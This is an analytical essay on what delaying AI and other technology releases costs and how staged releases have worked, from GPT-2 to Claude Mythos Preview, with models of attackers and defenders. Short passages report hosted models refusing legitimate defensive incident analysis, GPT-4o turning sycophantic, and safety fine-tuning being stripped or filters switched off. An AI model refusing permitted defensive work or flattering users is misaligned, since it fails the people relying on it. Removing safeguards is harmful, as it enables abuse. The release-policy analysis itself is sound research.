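Under the US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees and the FDA reviews their medicines more quickly. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the earlier access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life and caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

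That bound is deliberately extreme, because Philipson and colleagues blamed the law for every medicine withdrawn over safety since it took effect and assumed that those medicines had helped nobody. Even so, the lowest estimate of the benefit is more than three times as large. In money terms, however, Philipson and Sun put the gain from faster review at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so in the least favourable case the gain is only slightly larger than the cost.

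These figures are better evidence for speeding up reviews than for reducing them. The fees funded more reviewers, and companies still had to show that their medicines were safe and effective. If a safety review of an AI model takes three months because the evaluators are understaffed, hiring more of them could reduce the public's loss from the delay without lowering the standard. More staff would not speed up the discovery of effects that take years to appear.

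An estimate based on withdrawn medicines is also weak evidence about a product that could cause one enormous disaster, because the data include no such disaster. A bad medicine harms the patients who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it.

### When is a self-driving car safe enough?

For self-driving cars, researchers can directly compare the deaths caused by waiting with those caused by deploying. In their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, compared deaths if sales were allowed once the cars were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with deaths if sales had to wait until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

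Nobody knew how quickly people would buy automated vehicles or how quickly the vehicles would improve, so Kalra and Groves varied both across 500 scenarios in RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Over 15 years, early introduction saved more lives "in nearly all conditions", as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, waiting led to a similar number of deaths at best, and to more than half a million additional deaths in some scenarios.

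These totals are surprising because cars that are 10 per cent safer save few lives at first. About 35,200 people died on US roads in 2015. If such cars drove 5 per cent of all miles, they would prevent only about 176 deaths a year. Most of the benefit comes much later, when the cars have improved and become more common. Kalra and Groves expected early use to help the cars improve faster.

The number of deaths caused by a month's delay therefore depends heavily on how the cars improve. Suppose they would eventually prevent 75 per cent of those 35,200 yearly deaths, or 2,200 a month. If they can improve only by driving among the public, a month's delay pushes back every later stage by a month and eventually causes about 2,200 deaths. If engineers can improve them just as quickly on test tracks and in simulations, and people adopt the better cars immediately, the number is close to the 15 or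 so deaths that the early cars would have prevented that month.

Work on improving most language models would probably largely continue during the wait. Developers improve them mainly by training new versions, which they can do while withholding the current one. Feedback from users helps, but it can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o became too flattering.

#### What robotaxis have shown since

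Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now publishes enough crash data to test one of RAND's premises, that self-driving cars could become much safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that they had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

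Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and it compares its cars with human drivers on city streets rather than motorways. The comparisons are the company's own, although the research has been peer reviewed and Waymo must report crashes to the federal government. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results may therefore not apply to snowy rural roads.

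Even 270 million miles is a small sample for measuring deaths. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95 per cent confident that its cars were no worse. The much stronger evidence on injuries makes it likely that the cars also prevent deaths. But a regulator who insisted on direct proof before allowing any of them on the road would never have got it, because the cars have to be on the road to accumulate the miles.

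Waymo introduced its cars gradually, as a taxi service in selected places, and they are now much more than 10 per cent safer than human drivers. Its record therefore does not show that selling cars when they were only 10 per cent safer would have been wise. Kalra and Groves also assumed that someone could tell when a car was 10 per cent safer. Their results can help decide how high to set the standard, but they do not support releasing a car whose safety nobody has checked.

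Estimates of what the public loses by waiting should also include the chance that a rushed release causes an accident that delays the technology for longer than caution would have. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

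### Bostrom's argument for speed

The largest loss attributed to delay concerns superintelligence, which does not exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when humanity should launch it if it could either kill everyone or greatly lengthen their lives. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience, now compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary ageing and disease. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes his reply, "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

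Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence with never having it. Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, but would live another 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. Launching it gives that person a longer expected life as long as:

(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. Bostrom does not call such a risk acceptable. The simple model leaves out how the gains are shared and gives the thousandth extra year the same value as the first. His later models relax such assumptions and also allow for progress in safety research, a preference for earlier benefits, and a better quality of life after the launch. He still finds that a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

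Timing matters because people die during the wait, while safety research may reduce the risk. A simplified calculation, which is not one of Bostrom's own, shows how the two compare. Suppose superintelligence will either kill everyone or save everyone alive at the launch from death by ageing and disease. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If the risk at present is p, and a year of research would reduce it by d, the chance that a randomly chosen person alive today benefits is:

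Launch now: 1 − p

Launch in a year: 0.9925 × (1 − p + d)

With a risk of 20 per cent, waiting a year is better than launching now if research reduces the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. That seems easy to achieve while researchers are learning quickly. Waiting ten years is better than launching now only if the risk falls below about 13.7 per cent, and each further year of delay is justified only if it brings enough progress.

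Bostrom is less opposed to delay than his surgery comparison suggests. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). A pause at that point may be especially useful because researchers can study the actual system instead of guessing about it. However, he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

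#### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on counting only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. If people who might live in the future also count, the loss from human extinction would be vastly greater than the deaths of those alive at the time. Bostrom himself made this argument in a 2003 paper on delayed technology, calculating that, for a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

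The two papers start from different views about whose interests count, so they do not contradict each other. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside how to minimise the risk to humanity, and that a full judgement would have to include other important factors. He has also said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. In its defence, he points out that governments seldom give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

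The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing ahead and calls such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Someone can reject the paper's conclusion without appealing to the interests of future generations, because a person who thinks the danger is high, and that a few more years of research would reduce it considerably, has a selfish reason to wait.

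People also care about more than their own lifespan. Many parents would give up years of their own lives to make their children safer, and Bostrom accepts that this concern favours a later launch. Concern for one's elderly parents, however, favours an earlier one.

His argument applies poorly to the models that companies withhold today. The enormous benefit in his calculation comes from ending death by ageing, and the public loses nothing comparable when a company delays a chatbot by a few months. A delay could matter more for a model that would help end such deaths sooner. But the developer could still use that model internally for medical research, or let selected scientists use it, so the public would lose only the part of the benefit that depends on wider access.

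### People who bear the cost and people who bear the risk

In Bostrom's model, the case for hurrying depends on a person's age. Someone with five years left gains a great deal from an early launch and has little to lose. A ten-year-old could probably wait several decades and still benefit, but would lose a whole ordinary lifetime if the launch went wrong. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarian philosophers do, shortens Bostrom's best timelines further. People not yet born would miss nothing by a short delay and could lose any chance of existing if the launch went wrong.

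A patient often faces both the danger of a disease and the danger of the medicine for it, and can decide whether to take the medicine. With AI, the people harmed by a delay are more often different from the people harmed by a release. Releasing a new model earlier could help a software company with good engineers find and repair flaws in its own programs, but it would increase the risk to a small hospital with no security staff, because attackers would have the same model.

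A delay also harms some people more than others. In Italy, investors expected the ban to hurt younger and smaller firms more than established ones. A large company can pay experts to do much of what a chatbot does, but someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have no good alternative to a chatbot for explaining a tenancy agreement. By the formula at the start, that person loses a lot from a delay even if the average loss is small.

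Sometimes people who don't use an AI system benefit from it too. Quartz reports that Waymo's robotaxis had 93 per cent fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers did. A pedestrian who never rides in a robotaxi could reasonably object to sharing the street with one, because if the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, passengers would enjoy the convenience while pedestrians suffered many of the injuries.

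A single total can hide who gains and who loses. Suppose releasing the hospitals' letter-writing model would save 12,000 hours of staff time but expose one patient's medical records. Most people adding up the two sides would favour release, even though the staff would gain the time and the patient would lose her privacy. She might accept that if the saved time went into treating patients like her, but she would have no say if the decision rested on the total alone.

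## Staged release: access widened step by step

A staged release is a middle option between giving a new model to everyone and giving it to nobody. The developer widens access in steps and decides before each step whether to go ahead. Some people get the benefits early, and the developer can learn from their experience before the model reaches everyone else.

Waiting for complete verification means requiring all the evidence of safety before any release. A developer that releases a model in stages starts with less evidence and expects the early stages to supply more. This works only if the early stages can reveal the dangers that matter and the developer would stop after a bad result.

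### How a staged release works

Before the first stage, the developer has to decide what to widen at each step, what to watch for, how long to wait, and which results would stop the next step. It can widen access in several ways:

| What the developer widens | Example | Can the developer reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2, from smallest to largest | No, because people had downloaded the weights |
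| Group of users | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to cyber defenders first | Yes, if it hosts the model |
| Functions | OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions for a small group | Yes, if it hosts the model |
| Form of access | Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights | Only until the weights are out |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from closed to open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next four levels are staged release, a hosted service, access through an API, and downloadable weights. At the open end, anyone can also download the training data and code. As access widens, outsiders can study a model more thoroughly, but its developer has less control over misuse. Staged release differs from the other levels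 because it is a way of moving through them. Solaiman notes, for example, that GPT-2 began as a staged release but would now count as downloadable.

A release step can widen access more than the developer intended. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility. Someone without the right hardware or skills may be unable to use an open-weight model, while a closed model with a simple interface can reach a huge number of people. OpenAI had published versions of GPT-2 as files that took programming skill to use, but in May 2019 a programmer named Adam King built a website where anyone could try them by typing a sentence.

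A small first stage can reveal common faults but is likely to miss rare misuse. Suppose that each week one user in a million would do serious harm with a model. A four-week trial with 1,000 users would have a 0.4 per cent chance of including even one case. If the developer then opened the model to 10 million people, there would be about 40 cases in the next four weeks. The trial would probably reveal even less misuse if the developer had vetted the users, since vetting is meant to keep dangerous people out.

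The choice of early users also affects the feedback the developer gets. Researchers who depend on a company for early access may hesitate to publish embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets access first. The developer could no longer exclude its critics, although it would still decide whether to act on their findings.

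### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would not release the trained model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but not the training data or training code. In May, it adopted a plan to release larger versions in stages.

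| Month, 2019 | Parameters in the version published | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, and a simple program for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far, and a legal agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, and an updated report |

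The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes how OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse who showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The staff found no significant attempts to act on these ideas. They could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who do not usually plan in public, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

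OpenAI also gave four research institutions access to versions that the public did not yet have. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it could then produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories. According to OpenAI, the average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The last increase was small, which made the company more inclined to publish the full model.

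The results on detection were less encouraging. In August, OpenAI had written that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. By November, its best one was right about 95 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of a million product reviews were machine-written, a detector that correctly classified 95 per cent of both kinds would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fake reviews but also flag 49,500 genuine ones, so only about one accusation in six would be correct. OpenAI published the full model anyway, accepting that detection would also have to rely on human judgement and on other signs, such as how quickly an account posts.

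#### Whether the stages changed anything

None of these findings stopped OpenAI from publishing a version. In August, the company said Cornell's early results had made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. The same post announced the 774-million-parameter model, twice the size of the last one. OpenAI added that a partner's findings, or malicious use of this model, could still change its plan for the full model. But it did not say how much misuse would change the plan, so outsiders could not tell whether it was following a rule.

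Cornell researchers made the most useful comparison between versions, testing the three largest with private access to those not yet published. OpenAI could have obtained this comparison without publishing anything. The public stages mainly added monitoring that found no misuse, and evidence that people were using the smaller versions for helpful things such as completing code and correcting grammar. Neither is much evidence of how risky a larger model would be. Spammers would ignore a small model that writes too badly to be useful, even if they would use a better one.

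The final stage may have done little beyond adding delay. By November, other organisations had already released larger language models, so waiting could no longer keep models of this kind from anyone. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its original schedule to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release, which was a reasonable aim.

#### Criticism of OpenAI's approach

The day after the first announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics had reacted mostly negatively, and that some had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let journalists but not academics try the full model, and had listed risks instead of assessing them rigorously.

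The Foundation also objected to OpenAI's use of the term "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means that a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the manufacturer has had time to repair it. With GPT-2, no manufacturer could repair society's vulnerability to fake news, and OpenAI had set no date or plan for the full release. The May plan partly met these objections by adding stages and sharing the larger versions with selected researchers, but OpenAI still had not said what would have to happen before it released the full model.

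The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released. Others agreed with the principle but doubted that GPT-2 needed a staged release. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that a staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, although it might set a useful precedent.

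By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One was Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, who planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, and a colleague did publish theirs. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output.

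OpenAI's later results support only half of Cohen's argument. Solaiman and colleagues built their best detector from RoBERTa, a model of a different design that was already public, and it did better than a detector of similar capacity built from GPT-2. Detection researchers therefore needed GPT-2's weights less than Cohen thought. But they needed its output, and detectors trained on text from the largest version worked best. OpenAI had supplied such text in May, six months before it published the largest version, so it could help defenders without giving them the model, at least for this kind of defence.

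### Models that leak between stages

A leak can end a staged release before the developer decides to widen access. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered them under a noncommercial research licence and approved researchers' applications case by case. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the models. Users copied them to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for the copies to be taken down.

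Meta had tried to limit the group of users while giving them the weights, and this combination is fragile. If each of n recipients has an independent chance q of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each recipient of a model's weights has only a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent with 50 recipients and about 63 per cent with 1,000. In the month LLaMA was released, Solaiman warned that restricting who may download a model is unreliable, because researchers share things with colleagues. Recipients who use a model on the developer's machines never have the weights, so they cannot leak them.

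Meta did not become more restrictive after its access controls failed. According to Fortune (2023), the company said it would continue its open research practices. In July it released a successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially.

The same thing had happened to Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Stability AI planned to host the image generator before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted service began. A longer first stage probably wouldn't have helped much without better checks. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found no report that the trial before the release had tested whether people could make sexual images of real people without their consent. People who downloaded the model could easily switch off the filter meant to block sexual images. People soon used versions of Stable Diffusion to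 produce such images on a large scale.

Kamachee and colleagues contrast this with DALL-E 2, an image generator OpenAI had released four months earlier. OpenAI kept the weights private, blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, and could suspend users. Some sexual images got through, but the researchers know of no successful use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people at scale. OpenAI had also filtered sexual images out of the training data, so the two releases differed in more than hosting. The comparison still suggests that the safeguards at a given stage can matter more than how long the stage lasts.

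### OpenAI's open-weight model

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June he postponed the release, saying that the research team had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. That delay had little to do with safety, but on 11 July, days before the new date, he postponed the release again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He did not know how long this would take.

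OpenAI's main test imitated what a skilled criminal might do with the weights. Its researchers trained the model further to be as capable as possible at biology and cyberattacks, and to stop refusing harmful requests. Even then, it did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. It did slightly better than existing open-weight models in some biology tests. OpenAI published two versions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement.

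This was closer to the proposal than the staged release of GPT-2 was. OpenAI obtained its main safety evidence before the public had any access, and it tested the model after retraining it as attackers could. As far as is publicly known, the results confirmed the decision to publish, but OpenAI would have had a clear reason to stop if the retrained model had reached the "High" level. Watching people use a hosted version, for however long, would have been less informative than this test.

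The comparison with other open-weight models is the weaker part of OpenAI's argument, because releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5 per cent more capable of harm than the last, the tenth is about 63 per cent more capable of harm than the model they started from. Each release would pass the comparison, although nobody had decided that the total increase was acceptable. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this problem.

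### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that attackers could do great damage with it. Instead, Anthropic gave access to selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

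The defenders used the model to search for flaws to repair in their own programs and in widely shared open-source ones. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Later in April, Mozilla said that a new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found. But finding flaws was faster than repairing them. When Anthropic announced the programme, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired.

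Anthropic made models of this class generally available in June, once stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were in place. Unlike the last stage of GPT-2's release, this delay set the company back. In an October reply to a critic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic first had such models in February and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as reported by Constantin (2026) in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*.

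What Anthropic gave up is hard to measure. Amodei was defending his company's record and did not give a figure. The four months are also counted from when Anthropic first had the models, so they include the time any developer needs to test a new model and prepare it for customers. If that would have taken two months anyway, the restriction added only two more. A wider release was also held up by the expense of running the model, which Anthropic was working to reduce first, according to a draft announcement that leaked in March.

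Tests of the model's abilities led Anthropic to restrict access in April, and by its own account it opened access in June because the safeguards had improved. The restricted stage gave defenders time to repair flaws, a benefit even if Anthropic learned nothing from it. But trusted partners could not show how criminals would use the model, so Anthropic had to rely on attacks by its own testers to judge whether the safeguards would hold.

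The defenders' advantage was bound to be temporary. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. How much defenders gain from such a head start depends on how quickly they can fix flaws before others catch up.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI divided access by function when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Ordinary customers could use the model for most purposes, but only a small group got its strongest cyber functions. A translator or an accountant did not have to wait while the company worked out whom to trust with tools for attacking computers. Restricting only those functions burdens the public much less than delaying the whole model.

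Restricting functions gives less protection than restricting users, because the abilities are still in the model that everyone uses. A criminal would have had to break into Anthropic or one of its partners to use Claude Mythos Preview, but anyone with an account can try to get Astra to do what it is supposed to refuse. The public release therefore required evidence beforehand that the safeguards hold against determined attackers, since an attack could succeed on the first day.

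Here too, the decision to restrict access came from tests before release, not from watching the first users. Early users could still reveal weak safeguards or ordinary faults, and OpenAI could respond by changing or closing the hosted service.

Google also restricted initial access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, which it announced at the end of September. Companies can restrict a launch for many reasons, including to save computing power while demand is high. A restricted launch would count as a safety measure in its own right only if the company stated a question for the first users to help answer, and if some answer to it would prevent wider release.

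## Whom a delay holds back: attackers and defenders

Withholding a model delays only the people who cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes this point mathematically. A government's hackers might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a similar foreign model, but a small hospital's IT staff probably have none of these options. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers.

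### Three groups

The people whose access matters most for security fall into three groups:

- **Sophisticated attackers**, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute.
- **Opportunistic attackers** would misuse a model that was easy to get, but would not go to much trouble for it.
- **Distributed defenders** are the many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain software and protect networks.

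Commey assigns sophisticated attackers and defenders separate yearly rates for obtaining an adequate substitute. Each rate combines every route, including theft, independent development and rival releases. If a group's rate stays constant at r, the share of the group still without a substitute after t years is e^(−rt), and the average wait is 1/r years. The baseline rates, which are illustrative assumptions rather than measurements, are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

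Defenders can also lack a usable model even when companies sell access to hosted ones. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. According to Commey, the staff finished the analysis using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. Nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such work.

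### What release adds for each group

If everyone can use a model as soon as its developer releases it, release adds nothing for people who would have had a substitute by then anyway. For each group, the expected gain at time t is therefore:

Gain from release = usefulness of the model × e^(−rt)

The table applies the formula to Commey's baseline rates, with a rate of zero for opportunistic attackers.

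| Time since the decision | Sophisticated attackers without a substitute | Defenders without a substitute | Opportunistic attackers without a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% | 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | 100% |
| 3 years | 6% | 12% | 100% |

If the model is equally useful to both sides, release adds more for defenders than for sophisticated attackers at every date in the table. This result depends on which side finds substitutes for the model faster. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5. After a year, release has added 3.7 times as much for the attackers, because most of the defenders would have found a substitute by then anyway.

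Opportunistic attackers can reverse the ranking even at the baseline rates. Suppose defenders do as much good with a given amount of capability as sophisticated attackers do harm. After a year, release has given defenders 0.50 and sophisticated attackers 0.39, so the benefit exceeds the harm by 0.11 before opportunistic attackers are counted. Opportunistic attackers gain the full 1.00, so release does more harm than good if they do more than 11 per cent as much damage as sophisticated attackers with the same capability. This calculation leaves out the model's ordinary benefits, which favour release, and permanent losses, which count against it.

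A state that already has an equivalent model is an extreme case. Withholding another model doesn't change what that state can do, so the argument for withholding it has to be that this would stop other attackers or prevent permanent losses.

### Comparing four release policies

Commey puts these effects into a larger model that scores four policies. Each score adds up benefits minus harms over time, giving less weight to later years, and subtracts one-time penalties for irreversible losses. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores matter. The last column of the table comes from 2,048 combinations of assumptions about 13 inputs, such as how quickly each group finds substitutes and how much opportunistic misuse occurs.

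| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it scored best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.07 | 31% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access, with no release of the weights | −1.46 | 18% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.96 | 7% |

The shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access came first in 8 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges but 32 per cent with wider ones, so the shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. The best window in the baseline, 1.72 years, is not a recommended length either, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

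The results are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Controlled access was best in 25 per cent of combinations when attackers were slowest to find substitutes and in 13 per cent when they were fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse made a larger difference, with controlled access best in under 3 per cent of combinations when misuse was lowest and in 38 per cent when it was highest. Showing that foreign spies will get a model anyway therefore answers only part of the argument for withholding it.

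Safeguards on open weights perform well in this model, even though sophisticated attackers can remove them. In the baseline, the safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the AI model's value to defenders by 13 per cent. The deterrence figure may be too high, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the altered AI model with everyone else.

### The chance that defenders finish first

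A defender-first window gives selected defenders a head start only if they deploy protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. Let m and a be the yearly rates at which defenders deploy protection and attackers obtain a substitute, and let T be the length of the window in years.

The probability density for defenders finishing at time t is m × e^(−mt). The chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−at). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window, from 0 to T, gives:

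Chance of a head start = m/(m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)T))

Suppose a is still 0.95 and m is 2, so that defenders take six months on average. This is slower than Commey's baseline, where m is 2.5.

| Length of the window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 26% |
| 4 months | 42% |
| 6 months | 52% |
| 1 year | 64% |
| 2 years | 68% |

If many defenders work independently at this rate, the same figures give the average share of them who finish in time. The first four months of delay raise the chance of finishing in time by 42 percentage points, the next eight by 22, and the second year by only 3. The chance can never exceed m/(m + a), about 68 per cent, however late the public release, because in the remaining cases attackers get a substitute before defenders finish.

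Speeding up defenders can be better than giving them a longer window. If they doubled their rate to 4, a four-month window would give them a 65 per cent chance, about the same as a one-year window at the original rate. Paying for more people to test and install repairs could thus improve security as much as eight more months of withholding, without delaying other users.

If defenders are slow and attackers fast, a window can be nearly useless. Commey calculates that with m at 0.5 and a at 4, a one-year window gives defenders only an 11 per cent chance, and a longer one adds almost nothing.

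A security fix protects users only once they have installed it, and publishing it can help attackers while users wait to receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users to work out how to attack six recent releases of Firefox. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

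### A race between repairs and attacks

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models that race in more detail, as a game with three players. An AI developer moves first and chooses whether to release a new model to everyone, give it to defenders first for some number of weeks, or withhold it from both sides. A defender and an attacker then compete over the same software flaws.

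In each one-week round, either side can attempt one step. The attacker has to find a flaw and build a working attack. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install the repair, and the attacker can study it to learn how to attack those who have not installed it. Better AI makes most steps more likely to succeed in a given week, but it does not make users install repairs faster.

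Landolt and colleagues estimated success rates for five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. For Mythos Preview, the weekly chances are 31 per cent for finding a flaw, 26 per cent for building an attack, 31 per cent for writing a repair and 37 per cent for testing it. A step with success rate k takes 1/k weeks on average. Adding up the steps for one flaw, and leaving out attacks based on shipped repairs, gives:

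| Who has which model | Average time to a working attack | Average time to ship a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the stronger model, the attacker's lead doubles from about one and a half weeks to three. When only the defender gets it, the defender ships the repair first on average. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview barely changed the defender's overall result and made attacks more frequent.

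The developer in the game chooses the policy with the best result for defenders after subtracting a penalty for each week of delay. Because the success rates were uncertain, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of plausible rates for each step from one model to the next, and solved the game for a single flaw with each set.

| New model (model it replaces) | Share of draws in which early access for defenders was best | Median window | Average reduction in attacks compared with public release |
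|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Claude Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

Adding a second flaw lengthened the best early-access window for Mythos Preview from 12 weeks to 24. The conclusion that early access helps is therefore much more robust than any estimate of how long it should last.

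The result follows partly from the assumption in Landolt and colleagues' game that attackers cannot obtain the new model or anything like it until the window closes. This amounts to setting the attackers' rate in Commey's formula to zero. In a real 24-week window, if a rival published a comparable model in week 10, attackers could use it to their advantage for the remaining 14 weeks.

### What the papers assume and do not measure

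Commey lists six quantities that a real release decision would need and nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to obtain an adequate substitute
- how long defenders take, and at what cost
- how long defenders need to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers easy public access would add, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection wider access would produce, and how the cost of defending compares with the cost of attacking
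- how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work, and how long it takes to get an exception.

The success rates in *The Oracle's Gambit* are estimates from an AI model, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 benchmark results and other evidence, asked it to answer as five kinds of security expert, and averaged the answers. The range of 80 to 95 per cent reflects how much the five simulated experts disagreed. Because the same model played all five, their answers could share an error that more sampling would not reveal.

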